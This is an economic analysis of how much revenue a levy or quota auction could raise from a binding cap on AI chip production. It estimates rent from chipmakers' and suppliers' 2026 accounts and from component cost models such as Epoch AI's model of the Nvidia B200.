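# How much money a levy or quota auction on capped AI chips could raise

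## What a cap on AI chips does to prices and profits

An output cap on AI chips is a binding limit on how many chips, or how much total computing capacity, manufacturers may produce in a year. Several groups of researchers have proposed a cap to slow the development of dangerous AI systems, but no government has adopted one. If governments did, and buyers still wanted more chips than the cap allowed, the chips would sell for well above their production cost. Governments could collect part of the difference through a levy, which the seller pays per chip or per dollar of chip sales, or through a quota auction, in which a public body sells the right to produce a set number of chips under the cap.

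The amount a levy or auction could raise matters because a cap costs money. Inspectors have to verify it, and companies and countries that lose by it may want compensation before they agree to it. The amount depends on how tight the cap is, how much buyers are willing to pay for chips and what the chips cost to make.

### What a cap would limit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chip's designer, most often Nvidia, also sells the finished product. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits on silicon. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In the last major step, advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor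 and memory into one module with a process called CoWoS.

Few companies can make or package advanced AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), no other company packages chips at a scale or yield comparable to TSMC's. Inspectors could therefore count chips at a small number of sites. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so a cap without Chinese participation would miss some production.

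A limit on the number of chips would give makers a strong reason to pack more computing power into each one, so a workable cap would probably limit computing capacity instead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines a suitable unit, the H100-equivalent, as the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, or 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

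An output cap restricts only new production. It does not remove the installed stock, meaning the AI chips already made and in use.

### Which proposals limit production

Authors use "compute cap" for different limits, and only a limit on production makes new chips scarce. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than an agreed amount of computation, initially 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). Chipmakers could still make as many chips as they could sell. If anything, the ban would lower chip prices by removing buyers who want chips for the largest training runs.

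The If Anyone Builds It treaty sets the same 10²⁴ threshold for training. Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, and production would stop at any plant they could not track. Other plants could produce without a ceiling. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It explains that this is because the chips bring large benefits in permitted uses. It proposes a ban on all new AI chips only if tracking proves infeasible, and a ban would leave no new chips to charge for. Dues from member states would fund the treaty's agency.

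Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a very similar agreement. It would let an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, limit the world's total annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling enough chips to race ahead after withdrawing, while still allowing for replacement of aging chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". It is doubtful that the limit would bind, because the same agreement bans large training runs, which reduces demand for chips. A limit above what buyers want would create no scarcity and raise no revenue.

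Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and make production ceilings a central tool. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and others would agree on quotas and divide them among their domestic manufacturers, who would need licenses to produce. They base this on the yearly quotas the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on OPEC's oil quotas. Unless governments charged for the quotas, the manufacturers who received them would keep the gain from scarcity.

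The scenario closest to a quota auction is "Plan A" by Larsen and colleagues (2026), which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes. Countries would cap their total production of robots and computing hardware and auction permits. Companies could trade the permits, and the state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a scheme modeled on carbon markets. It would cap the electrical power that large AI companies use each year for inference (running finished models), but not limit training or chip production. Companies would receive tradable allowances for free, so the government would raise no revenue. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances because they fear that firms would otherwise move to countries without the scheme.

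Governments have so far taken other approaches. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in arms-embargoed countries and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule is meant to limit China's remote use of American chips, according to the Associated Press (*Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Such rules change who may buy or rent a chip. Senator Sanders's 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. That would limit the space available for chips, and the gains from scarcity would go to owners of existing data centers.

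### Rent and its two parts

Economists describe buyers with a demand curve, which gives the number of chips they would take at each price. When makers may sell only a limited quantity, the price climbs until the number of chips that buyers still want equals the number on sale. The gain is then

rent = (capped price − production cost) × capped quantity

Production cost is the cost of making one more chip, excluding research and design the firm has already paid for. Strictly, rent is what buyers pay above production cost plus a normal return on investment, the profit investors need to stay in the business. The formula counts that return as rent, so it overstates rent by the amount chip firms must earn back on factories and design work.

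In an invented example, an industry sells 100 chips a year at $30 each, and each chip costs $10 to make. Its rent is $20 × 100 = $2,000, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, is two-thirds. If a cap then halves output to 50 chips and the price rises to $60, rent rises to $50 × 50 = $2,500.

Part of this $2,500 is existing rent, which chip firms and their suppliers earn at today's prices without any cap. On the 50 chips still made, it comes to $20 × 50 = $1,000. The rest is cap-induced rent, which arises because the cap raises the price, and comes to $30 × 50 = $1,500. The cap also eliminates another $1,000 of existing rent on the 50 chips no longer made.

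Who is better off under the cap depends on how the rent is split. If the state collects nothing, the chip industry gains $500 from the cap. If the state takes only the rent created by the cap, the industry keeps $1,000, half of what it had. The capture rate, the share of the rent that goes to the state rather than to producers, traders or smugglers, is then 60 percent. If the state takes everything, the industry loses its whole $2,000. The state could take at most $500 without leaving chip firms poorer than before the cap.

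All of this depends on the $60 price, and so on the price elasticity of demand. This is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. In the example, sales halve when the price doubles, an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price would need to rise only to $40 to halve sales. Cap-induced rent would fall to $500 and total rent to $1,500, less than the industry earned before the cap.

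The $30 price is a reason to take the higher elasticity seriously. A seller without rivals cuts output as long as doing so raises its profit. With a production cost of $10, it would charge exactly $30 if the elasticity were 1.5, but at 0.5 it would already have raised the price. A cap can therefore add to total rent only if chip firms now charge less than the most profitable price, perhaps because competitors restrain them or because they want to keep their customers.

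### Levy or auction

Suppose the government knows the demand curve, the cap is 50 chips and many makers compete. Each chip sells for $60 and costs $10 to make, so makers bid the quota price up to $50 per chip and the auction raises $2,500. A levy of $50 per chip raises the same amount. Buyers pay $60 either way, because the price depends on the number of chips, and the levy comes out of the makers' rent. A smaller levy would leave more of the rent with the makers but would not lower the price.

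In Bornstein and Bedi's model, the number of free allowances a company holds does not affect how much computing it does. A company that pays *a* for each operation, and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b*, performs (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) operations, where *k* describes how fast extra computation improves its results. Charging for allowances instead of giving them away would therefore move money to the state without changing the amount of computing. However, the model treats each company's allowance as fixed, while the paper's own allocation rule grants more to companies that compute more, which weakens the incentive to economize.

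A levy and a quota auction give different results when the government misjudges how much buyers value chips. In the next table, the cap stays at 50 chips and the government expects a price of $60, but buyers value every chip at $20 more or $20 less than forecast. The numbers are again invented, and makers produce a chip whenever its price covers the cost and the charge.

| Price that buyers will pay for 50 chips | Quota auction raises | Levy of $50 a chip raises | Levy of five-sixths of the price raises |
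|---|---|---|---|
| $60, as forecast | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $80 | $3,500 | $2,500 | about $3,330 |
| $40 | $1,500 | about $830, on 17 chips | about $830, on 17 chips |

When demand is strong, the fixed levy leaves the makers with $1,000 that an auction would have collected, while a percentage levy collects most of it. When demand is weak, both levies are so high that output drops far below the cap, and revenue falls with it. A cautious government could set the levy at $30, which raises $1,500 in all three cases and never pushes output below the cap. It could also revise the rate as prices come in. The government needs no forecast to run an auction, but bidders need one, and they will offer less if they must pay long before they know what their chips will sell for.

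Competition among makers is a strong assumption because one designer accounts for the vast majority of AI chips. A single seller facing the $50 levy would earn more by making 25 chips and selling them at $75 than by making all 50, and the levy would raise $1,250. Selling the whole quota in advance as one lot avoids this, since a company that has already paid for the right to make 50 chips gains nothing by making fewer. But a lone bidder has no reason to bid high. The government could let cloud companies and AI developers bid instead of the designer. They would still have to buy the chips from the designer, and if it kept its price at $30, they would pay at most $30 for the quota for each chip. The auction would then collect the cap-induced rent but not the existing rent. If the designer raised its price, the auction would also lose part of the cap-induced rent.

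### The gain on chips already in use

Scarcity raises the value of old chips as well as new ones. If the invented industry already had 200 chips in use when the price rose from $30 to $60, and buyers considered them as good as new, the chips' owners would gain $6,000, more than twice what the auction raises. Real chips lose value as they age, so the ratio would differ, but a charge on new chips collects none of this gain.

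The chips already in use also delay the rise in price. If 200 chips are in use and none retire, halving a year's output from 100 to 50 cuts the total at the end of that year from 300 to 250, or by one-sixth. What buyers will pay for a new chip depends on that total, so the price would probably rise slowly at first and then faster as old chips wear out. Scher and colleagues expect chips to wear out within a few years of service.

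*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats selling permits as equivalent to a tax on computing hardware and robots, but harder for companies to evade because they must pay before they build. This equivalence holds only for hardware built under the permits, so companies with chips from before the cap pay nothing and still benefit. Neither draft treaty would change that, since large data centers would stay in private hands under monitoring, according to the commentary in *If Anyone Builds It*.

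To reach these owners, a government would have to tax the possession or use of chips. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists electricity, water, revenue and reserved computing capacity as possible tax bases, and data center owners among the possible payers. Bornstein and Bedi discuss an existing proposal to tax data centers $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, and object that it would penalize those running on clean energy and push companies to relocate. An electricity tax would also fall most heavily on old, inefficient chips, which gain least from scarcity. A charge on computing capacity would match owners' gains better, and governments might already have the records it requires. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would require each country to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing their location, type and quantity, and to update it at least every 90 days.

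## What company accounts show about present profits

Company accounts are the best evidence of how large the rent is today. However, chip firms and their suppliers report profits for whole companies or broad divisions, so any estimate requires separating AI profits from the rest.

### Nvidia

Nvidia has by far the largest AI-chip business. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it sold $107.6 billion of data-center products, 110 percent more than a year earlier, out of total sales of $115.8 billion. Everything it sold cost about $29 billion to produce, which left a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Operating expenses, which include research, design, sales and administration, were another $9.2 billion. Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, was $77.5 billion.

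Data-center products bring in 93 percent of Nvidia's sales, so applying the company's average margin to them should cause little error. At that margin, they earned about $72 billion of operating income in the quarter, or $288 billion at an annual rate. But Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia's rack-scale systems combine processors, memory and networking, each with its own costs. Part of the $72 billion is therefore profit on switches and other equipment that an output cap would not limit. A company facing a percentage levy on chips might cut its chip price and charge more for the switches to reduce what it owes.

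For the current quarter, Nvidia expects sales of about $130 billion and a lower gross margin of 71 to 72 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the drop to higher component and manufacturing costs, which Nvidia is absorbing to honor prices it had already agreed with customers. Some of the rent is therefore moving from Nvidia to its suppliers. After forecast operating expenses of $11 billion, operating income would be about $82 billion. The quarter is a week longer than the last one, so weekly profit would slip from about $6.0 billion to $5.9 billion.

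Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply. A company that has more orders than chips and keeps its prices unchanged is charging less than buyers would pay. This weakens the objection that Nvidia must already charge the most profitable price, and makes it more likely that a cap would add to total rent. Nvidia plans new prices for its next fiscal year but expects its gross margin to recover only to 72 or 73 percent. If it later raised prices enough to push its margin higher, it would collect, even without a cap, some of the rent that a forecaster might attribute to the cap.

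### The rest of the chain

Two other American companies sell AI chips on a large scale. AMD, which makes competing GPUs, had data-center sales of $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). That figure includes ordinary server processors. Broadcom (2026), which develops custom accelerators and networking chips for large customers, reported AI chip sales of $16.7 billion and expects $21.7 billion in the following quarter. Its company-wide adjusted gross margin, which leaves out some expenses and covers a large software business, was 75 percent. Sci-Tech Today's *Broadcom Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings* describes its AI products as lowering that margin.

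High-performance computing, TSMC's narrowest relevant category, brought in 68 percent of its sales. That category is broader than AI alone (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The company's operating income was $27.4 billion, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026).

The memory makers report even higher margins. SK hynix (2026) kept 80 percent of its sales as operating profit, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) converts to $62.2 billion. Samsung's chip division earned $79.8 billion on sales of $110.2 billion, according to Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026). Micron had operating income of $43.8 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for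 Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026) lists Micron's sales by business unit.

The next table compares these results in billions of dollars. Sales are for the narrowest published category that includes AI chips or their parts, while operating profit is for the whole company or, for Samsung, the whole chip division.

| Company | Quarter ended (2026) | Sales category | Sales in quarter | Sales at annual rate | Gross margin | Operating profit in quarter | Operating margin |
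|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 25 | Data center | 107.6 | 430 | 74.8% | 77.5 | 67% |
| Broadcom | August 2 | AI chips and networking | 16.7 | 67 | 75% (adjusted) | 16.0 | 54% |
| AMD | September | Data center, with server processors | 8.5 | 34 | 55% (adjusted, forecast) | 2.4 (net income) | 18% (net) |
| TSMC | September 30 | High-performance computing | 31.8 | 127 | 66.4% | 27.4 | 59% |
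| SK Hynix | September 30 | All products | 78.1 | 312 | – | 62.2 | 80% |
| Samsung | September 30 | All chips | 110.2 | 441 | – | 79.8 | 72% |
| Micron | September 3 | Cloud and data-center memory | 34.3 | 137 | 86.8% | 43.8 | 81% |

Chip designers' margins differ enough to affect the design of a levy. For each $100 of sales, Nvidia spends about $25 on producing the goods it sells, while AMD expects to spend $45. A levy of 60 percent of the price would leave Nvidia $15 to cover its other expenses and profit, but AMD would lose $5 before other expenses unless prices rose. A government that wanted to keep AMD in the market would have to set a lower rate and leave Nvidia with much of its rent. A quota auction has a similar limit, because rivals with thinner margins would stop bidding before the price reached the most Nvidia could pay.

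The table omits Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, so its totals are too low for the whole world. The omission matters most for a cap that includes China. A cap without China might increase Huawei's profits.

### Why profits add up and revenues do not

Nvidia's sales already include what it pays TSMC and the memory makers, so adding all their revenues together counts those payments twice. In an invented example, a memory maker spends $2 to make memory that it sells for $6, and a foundry spends $3 on processing that it sells for $8. The designer buys both, spends $4 of its own on boards and assembly, and sells the finished module for $40. The three firms' revenues add up to $54, although the final buyer paid only $40. Their profits of $4, $5 and $22 add up to $31, which is the $40 price minus the $9 that the three firms spent on production.

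The firms' profits can be added together because each firm subtracts its payments to the others before it reports a profit. Timing complicates the sum, since a memory maker books its profit when it ships the memory, months before the designer sells the finished system. When sales are growing quickly, suppliers' profits in any quarter come partly from chips that the designers have not yet sold. The quarters in the table also end on different dates, from early August for Broadcom to late October.

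Profits on other products are a bigger problem. The operating profits in the table for SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron add up to about $186 billion, more than twice Nvidia's, but most of this comes from products other than the memory inside AI chips.

### How much of the memory profit belongs to AI chips

Memory makers sell both HBM for AI chips and ordinary memory for servers, computers and phones. SK Hynix attributes its record quarter largely to ordinary server memory and the newest HBM. Samsung's memory business brings in about 96 percent of its chip division's sales, but the company does not publish a separate profit for it (Hardwareluxx, *KI-Boom lässt Samsungs Umsatz und Gewinn explodieren*, 2026).

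Nvidia's costs put a rough ceiling on how much of the memory makers' profit comes from AI chips. Everything Nvidia sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion, including processors, packaging, memory, boards and networking equipment. Even if all of that had gone to the three memory makers, it would have made up only 12 percent of their sales of about $243 billion. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia is now buying well ahead of its sales and has committed to take $69 billion of supplies in the current quarter. Still, the memory in AI chips cannot account for most of the memory makers' $186 billion profit.

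AI demand has raised the rest of that profit indirectly. Reuters, as cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the boom in AI memory tightened the supply of conventional chips and drove up their prices. Micron's unit that sells memory for phones and computers had an operating margin of 88 percent, while its cloud memory unit had the lowest margin of its four units, at 76 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. A levy on AI chips would collect nothing on memory sold to phone makers. A cap might even shrink this profit, since memory makers with fewer HBM orders could switch production lines to conventional memory and lower its price.

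HBM is also less profitable for its makers than it appears, because ordinary memory earns high margins too. If SK Hynix can use the same factory space to make server memory at a similar margin, the true cost of making HBM includes the profit it gives up on server memory, and HBM earns little rent of its own. However, much of the present margin on ordinary memory comes from the AI boom, so it is a poor guide to what memory makers could earn in a world with far fewer AI chips.

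A better way to estimate what suppliers earn from AI chips is to start with what the designers spend. At the company-wide margins in the table, the goods behind Nvidia's data-center sales cost about $27 billion a quarter and those behind AMD's cost just under $4 billion. Broadcom's AI products probably cost between $4 billion and $7 billion, depending on how far their margin falls below the company average. The total is roughly $36 billion a quarter, or $145 billion at an annual rate. A first guess is that a third of this goes to TSMC, a third to memory makers, and a third to makers of boards, cables and other parts, who keep 10 percent as profit. Suppliers would then make a profit of about 49 cents on each dollar, or $70 billion a year. Models of what each chip contains can replace this assumed split.

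The research group Epoch AI estimates the same spending from the number of chips each designer produced and the components in each one. It puts the 2025 component bill of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at about $53 billion, which covers logic chips, packaging, HBM and assembly, but not the racks, networking and cooling around them. Nvidia's data-center sales in a single quarter of that year were almost as large, at about $51 billion. Since then those sales have doubled and memory prices have risen, so an annual rate of $145 billion, which includes racks and networking, is plausible. Epoch AI's count, too, excludes Huawei.

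### Chips that nobody sells

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers. They sell customers computing time on these chips, so the chips have no market price and the profits from them are included in the accounts of the cloud business. The firms that get the chips made for Google and Amazon, such as Broadcom, report a profit on that work. None of these accounts show how much Google or Amazon gains by not paying Nvidia's price for the same computing capacity.

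This gain has to be estimated from what the chips would cost to buy. Nvidia charges about four times what its goods cost. If Broadcom's gross margin on AI products is 60 percent, the $16.7 billion its customers paid in a quarter bought goods that cost Broadcom $6.7 billion. At Nvidia's markup, the same goods would sell for about $26.5 billion, so the customers would have saved almost $10 billion in the quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If Broadcom's margin were 75 percent, the saving would disappear, because its markup would match Nvidia's.

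Even the $40 billion estimate depends on two generous assumptions, that a dollar spent on a custom chip buys as much useful computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's parts, and that all of Broadcom's AI sales are chips rather than networking equipment. But it leaves out custom chips that do not pass through Broadcom, which may include Amazon's. A more reliable method would measure the computing capacity of all custom chips in H100-equivalents and value it at what Nvidia's customers pay.

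A levy set as a percentage of sales would either miss this rent or force officials to argue with Google about what its chips are worth. A levy per H100-equivalent or an auction of production quotas would not require officials to value the chips. Custom chips also limit what Nvidia can charge, because cloud companies that find Nvidia too expensive can build more of their own. An analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, and she avoided the question.

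### From margin to rent

To get from these margins to rent, an estimate has to subtract research spending, the return on factories and a reward for past risk.

Research spending is the easiest part to remove, because operating income is calculated after deducting it. The three designers' gross profit on AI products is around $390 billion a year at the margins in the table, and their operating expenses reduce it to about $330 billion. Whether to subtract research at all depends on the purpose. The chips on sale today are already designed, so taking the profit that repays that research would not reduce this year's output, but it would give the companies less reason to pay for the next design. A government that wants slower progress in AI might accept that, although it would still need someone to design replacements for aging chips.

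Factories matter more to TSMC than to the designers. Broadcom spent only $0.5 billion on capital equipment in its quarter, while TSMC spent $13.8 billion. TSMC's accounts already deduct the wear of its factories, but not the return that investors expect on their money. If TSMC has invested five years of spending at the present rate, or $277 billion, and investors want 10 percent a year, they would need $28 billion, about a quarter of its annual operating profit of $110 billion. This probably overstates the investment, since TSMC spent less in the past. For Samsung's chip division, the same calculation takes only 9 percent of profit, because memory profits are now so large.

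A stricter test would treat all of TSMC's current investment as a cost of staying in business. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports free cash flow, the cash left after investment, of $14.9 billion for the quarter, or just over half of operating profit. This test is too strict because TSMC has around 25 new factories planned or under construction, and most of its investment is for growth that an output cap would make unnecessary.

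The reward for past risk is the hardest to judge. Investors backed Nvidia when nobody knew how many AI chips the world would want, and they also backed companies that never earned much. They would not have invested in any of these companies without expecting the winners' profits to cover the losers' losses. Memory makers face a similar risk over time. In the same quarter of 2025, Micron's operating margin was 32 percent, and Samsung's chip division made about one-fifteenth of what it makes now. If AI spending fell sharply, much of today's profit would vanish, and investors would see the profits of the good years as compensation for the bad ones.

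Nvidia's accounts suggest that it earns more than investors require to fund it. Its quarterly operating income rose from $36.0 billion to $77.5 billion in a year, while its operating expenses rose by only $3.4 billion. Investors were already willing to fund the company at the lower profit, so they probably did not require the increase. This is an imperfect measure, because some of them bought shares expecting this growth. In the latest quarter Nvidia also paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share purchases, three times its operating expenses, which suggests that it earns far more than its research and sales teams can use.

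Governments already take part of these profits through corporate tax. TSMC's profit was $28.5 billion before tax and $23.9 billion after tax, so tax took about 16 percent. Nvidia's tax rate is harder to see because its net income also includes gains and losses on other items. The gap between its operating income and net income was 16 percent of operating income in the latest quarter and 6 percent in the one before. If companies could deduct a levy from taxable profit, each $100 collected from TSMC would reduce Taiwan's tax revenue by about $16. An international fund that collected the levy would therefore gain partly at the expense of the countries where chip firms pay tax.

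### A range for existing rent

The next table gives three estimates of existing rent in billions of dollars, before corporate tax and at the annual rate of the latest quarters. The middle estimate is operating profit, minus about $10 billion for the normal return on suppliers' factories, plus half of the possible $40 billion gain on custom chips. The high estimate does not subtract the designers' operating expenses and assumes that suppliers keep 60 cents of each dollar the designers spend. The low estimate counts only the growth in profit from a year earlier, because it treats all of the earlier profit as a necessary reward for investment and risk.

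| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD | 180 | 330 | 380 |
| TSMC, memory makers and other suppliers | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| Cloud companies' gain on custom chips | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 225 | 410 | 510 |

Existing rent is therefore probably between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, and the best single guess is about $400 billion. If other companies pay tax at TSMC's rate, governments already receive around $65 billion of that. The range applies to today's output and prices, and both are changing quickly. Nvidia expects its sales to grow by about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, which would push total rent well above the range if margins held. An output cap would tend to lower the total.

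The weakest assumption is how much of Nvidia's profit its investors needed to take the risk. It explains $134 billion of the $185 billion difference between the low and middle estimates. The uncertain split of memory profits changes the total by a few tens of billions, as long as ordinary memory is excluded. Better accounts would not settle how much Nvidia's investors needed, because that depends on what they expected years ago and how they would react to losing part of the gain now.

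## What chip cost models show

Cost models estimate what a single AI chip costs to make, which company accounts do not show. They add up the cost of the chip's silicon, memory, packaging and production losses, then compare the total with its price.

### The cost of one B200

Epoch AI built such a model for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip. Few of the inputs are public, so Epoch AI gave each one a range of plausible values. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from every range and adding up the cost.

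The B200 has two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, each about 800 square millimeters. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts the dies. About 62 dies of this size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70 percent of them work, most likely 60 percent. At 60 percent, a wafer yields 37 good dies at about $460 each, or roughly $900 for the pair. At 40 percent, the pair would cost about $1,400, which is a small difference for a chip that sells for $30,000 or more.

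Memory costs more. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory before the current HBM4, at an estimated $14 to $17 per gigabyte. At the most likely price of $15, the memory costs about $2,900.

Packaging is the least certain part, because TSMC does not publish what Nvidia pays for CoWoS. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging and assigns 70 to 85 percent of it to CoWoS. It then bases Nvidia's share on the company's 63 to 70 percent of CoWoS capacity, raised by up to 30 percent because Blackwell packages are unusually complex. Dividing the result among 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips gives about $1,100 each. Epoch AI elsewhere prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the variant Blackwell uses, at $17,000. As a rough check, $1,100 a chip at that price means about 15 packages per wafer, which is plausible for a package this large.

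When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass and divides the cost of dies and memory by the pass rate. At a pass rate of 79 percent, failures raise the cost of these parts from $3,800 to $4,800 per working chip. The remaining $500 covers the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

Somala estimates the production cost of Nvidia's B200 chip at about $6,400 in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is around 80 percent, while its company-wide margin was about 73 percent. Somala attributes the gap to Nvidia selling Blackwell chips mostly inside servers and racks, whose other components probably have lower margins. If those components had a 50 percent margin and made up a fifth of a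 customer's bill, a chip margin of 82 percent would fall to about 75 percent overall. Research spending does not explain the gap, because neither margin deducts it. Large customers may also pay less than the reported prices. At $25,000 a chip, the margin would be 74 percent, close to the company-wide figure.

Nvidia's losses on another chip offer some support for this kind of model. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing the write-off by the modeled cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many were left unsold.

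### Production cost along the whole chain

The $6,400 is what Nvidia pays, so it includes its suppliers' profits. The rent formula uses the whole supply chain's production cost, which is much lower. TSMC receives about $2,250 for each working B200, including the cost of parts lost in packaging. At its current gross margin of 66 percent, the work costs TSMC about $750. Memory makers receive about $3,650. They do not publish a margin for HBM, but if their costs are 40 percent of revenue, the memory costs them about $1,450. With $500 for other parts, the total production cost is roughly $2,700.

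At a price of $35,000, the supply chain therefore earns about $32,300 on each chip before paying for research, factories and other overheads, and Nvidia keeps $28,600 of that. If the guess about memory makers' costs is wrong by half, the total changes by no more than about $750. An estimate of revenue under a cap depends far more on the price buyers will pay than on the production cost.

### Spending by the four largest designers

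The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of the component bill of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, in billions of dollars.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Advanced packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic dies | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Memory's share rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Allowing for error in the memory estimate alone, Epoch AI puts the early share between 48 and 56 percent and the later one between 60 and 67 percent. The ranges overlap only if every component estimate is wrong in the direction that narrows the gap, so the rise is probably real. Designers now put far more memory in each chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its later Blackwell chip, the B300, has 288.

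The shortage also moved from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and by the end of 2025 the designers were using 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But they used only about a tenth of the most advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers and other customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

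These shares can replace the assumption that TSMC, memory makers and makers of other parts each receive a third of what designers spend. If 70 percent of the $145 billion a year went to the chips themselves and the rest to racks and networking, memory makers would receive about $64 billion, TSMC $28 billion and the others $53 billion. Suppliers' total profit would be $72 billion, almost the same as the earlier $70 billion, but memory makers would earn more than two-thirds of it instead of about half. This estimate still applies the memory companies' overall margins to HBM, which has recently been less profitable than ordinary memory.

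### What memory will cost in 2027

Memory makers usually set HBM prices in yearly contracts, so those prices lag the rest of the memory market. Analysts quote HBM prices per gigabit, which is an eighth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's figure of $15 per gigabyte is about $1.88 per gigabit.

SK Hynix told investors on October 28 that it had settled 2027 volumes and prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with its main customers (박 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Samsung announced a day later that it had sold its whole 2027 supply at its target prices. Neither company disclosed its prices or the size of the increase (이, *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"*, covers both announcements).

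According to The Tribune, Korean media reported that Samsung had proposed a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit for HBM4, compared with about $1.50 for its HBM3E. Samsung did not confirm this.

Brokers and reporters give conflicting accounts of what customers agreed to pay. Cantor, an American investment bank, heard at a trade fair in August that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, or $4 per gigabit, while Broadcom would pay $36 and AMD $40 per gigabyte (박 (2026), in *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). In October an analyst at Eugene Investment, a Korean broker, put Samsung's price between about $4 and the high $4 range per gigabit, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. 권 also wrote, without naming a source, that some of SK Hynix's HBM4 had reached only the low $3 range per gigabit in unfinished talks. The two accounts of SK Hynix's price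 differ by about a fifth, which matters because SK Hynix is the largest HBM supplier this year.

Forecasts of HBM prices for the whole market are higher than most analysts expected in the summer. In August some analysts expected prices to rise by more than 50 percent in 2027 and the bank UBS expected 79 percent, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). On September 29 TrendForce itself forecast that the average price would rise 121 percent, from $1.74 to $3.84 per gigabit (udn, *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*). Its November update forecast a 122 percent rise but slightly lower prices, from $1.67 to $3.70 (Sean 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

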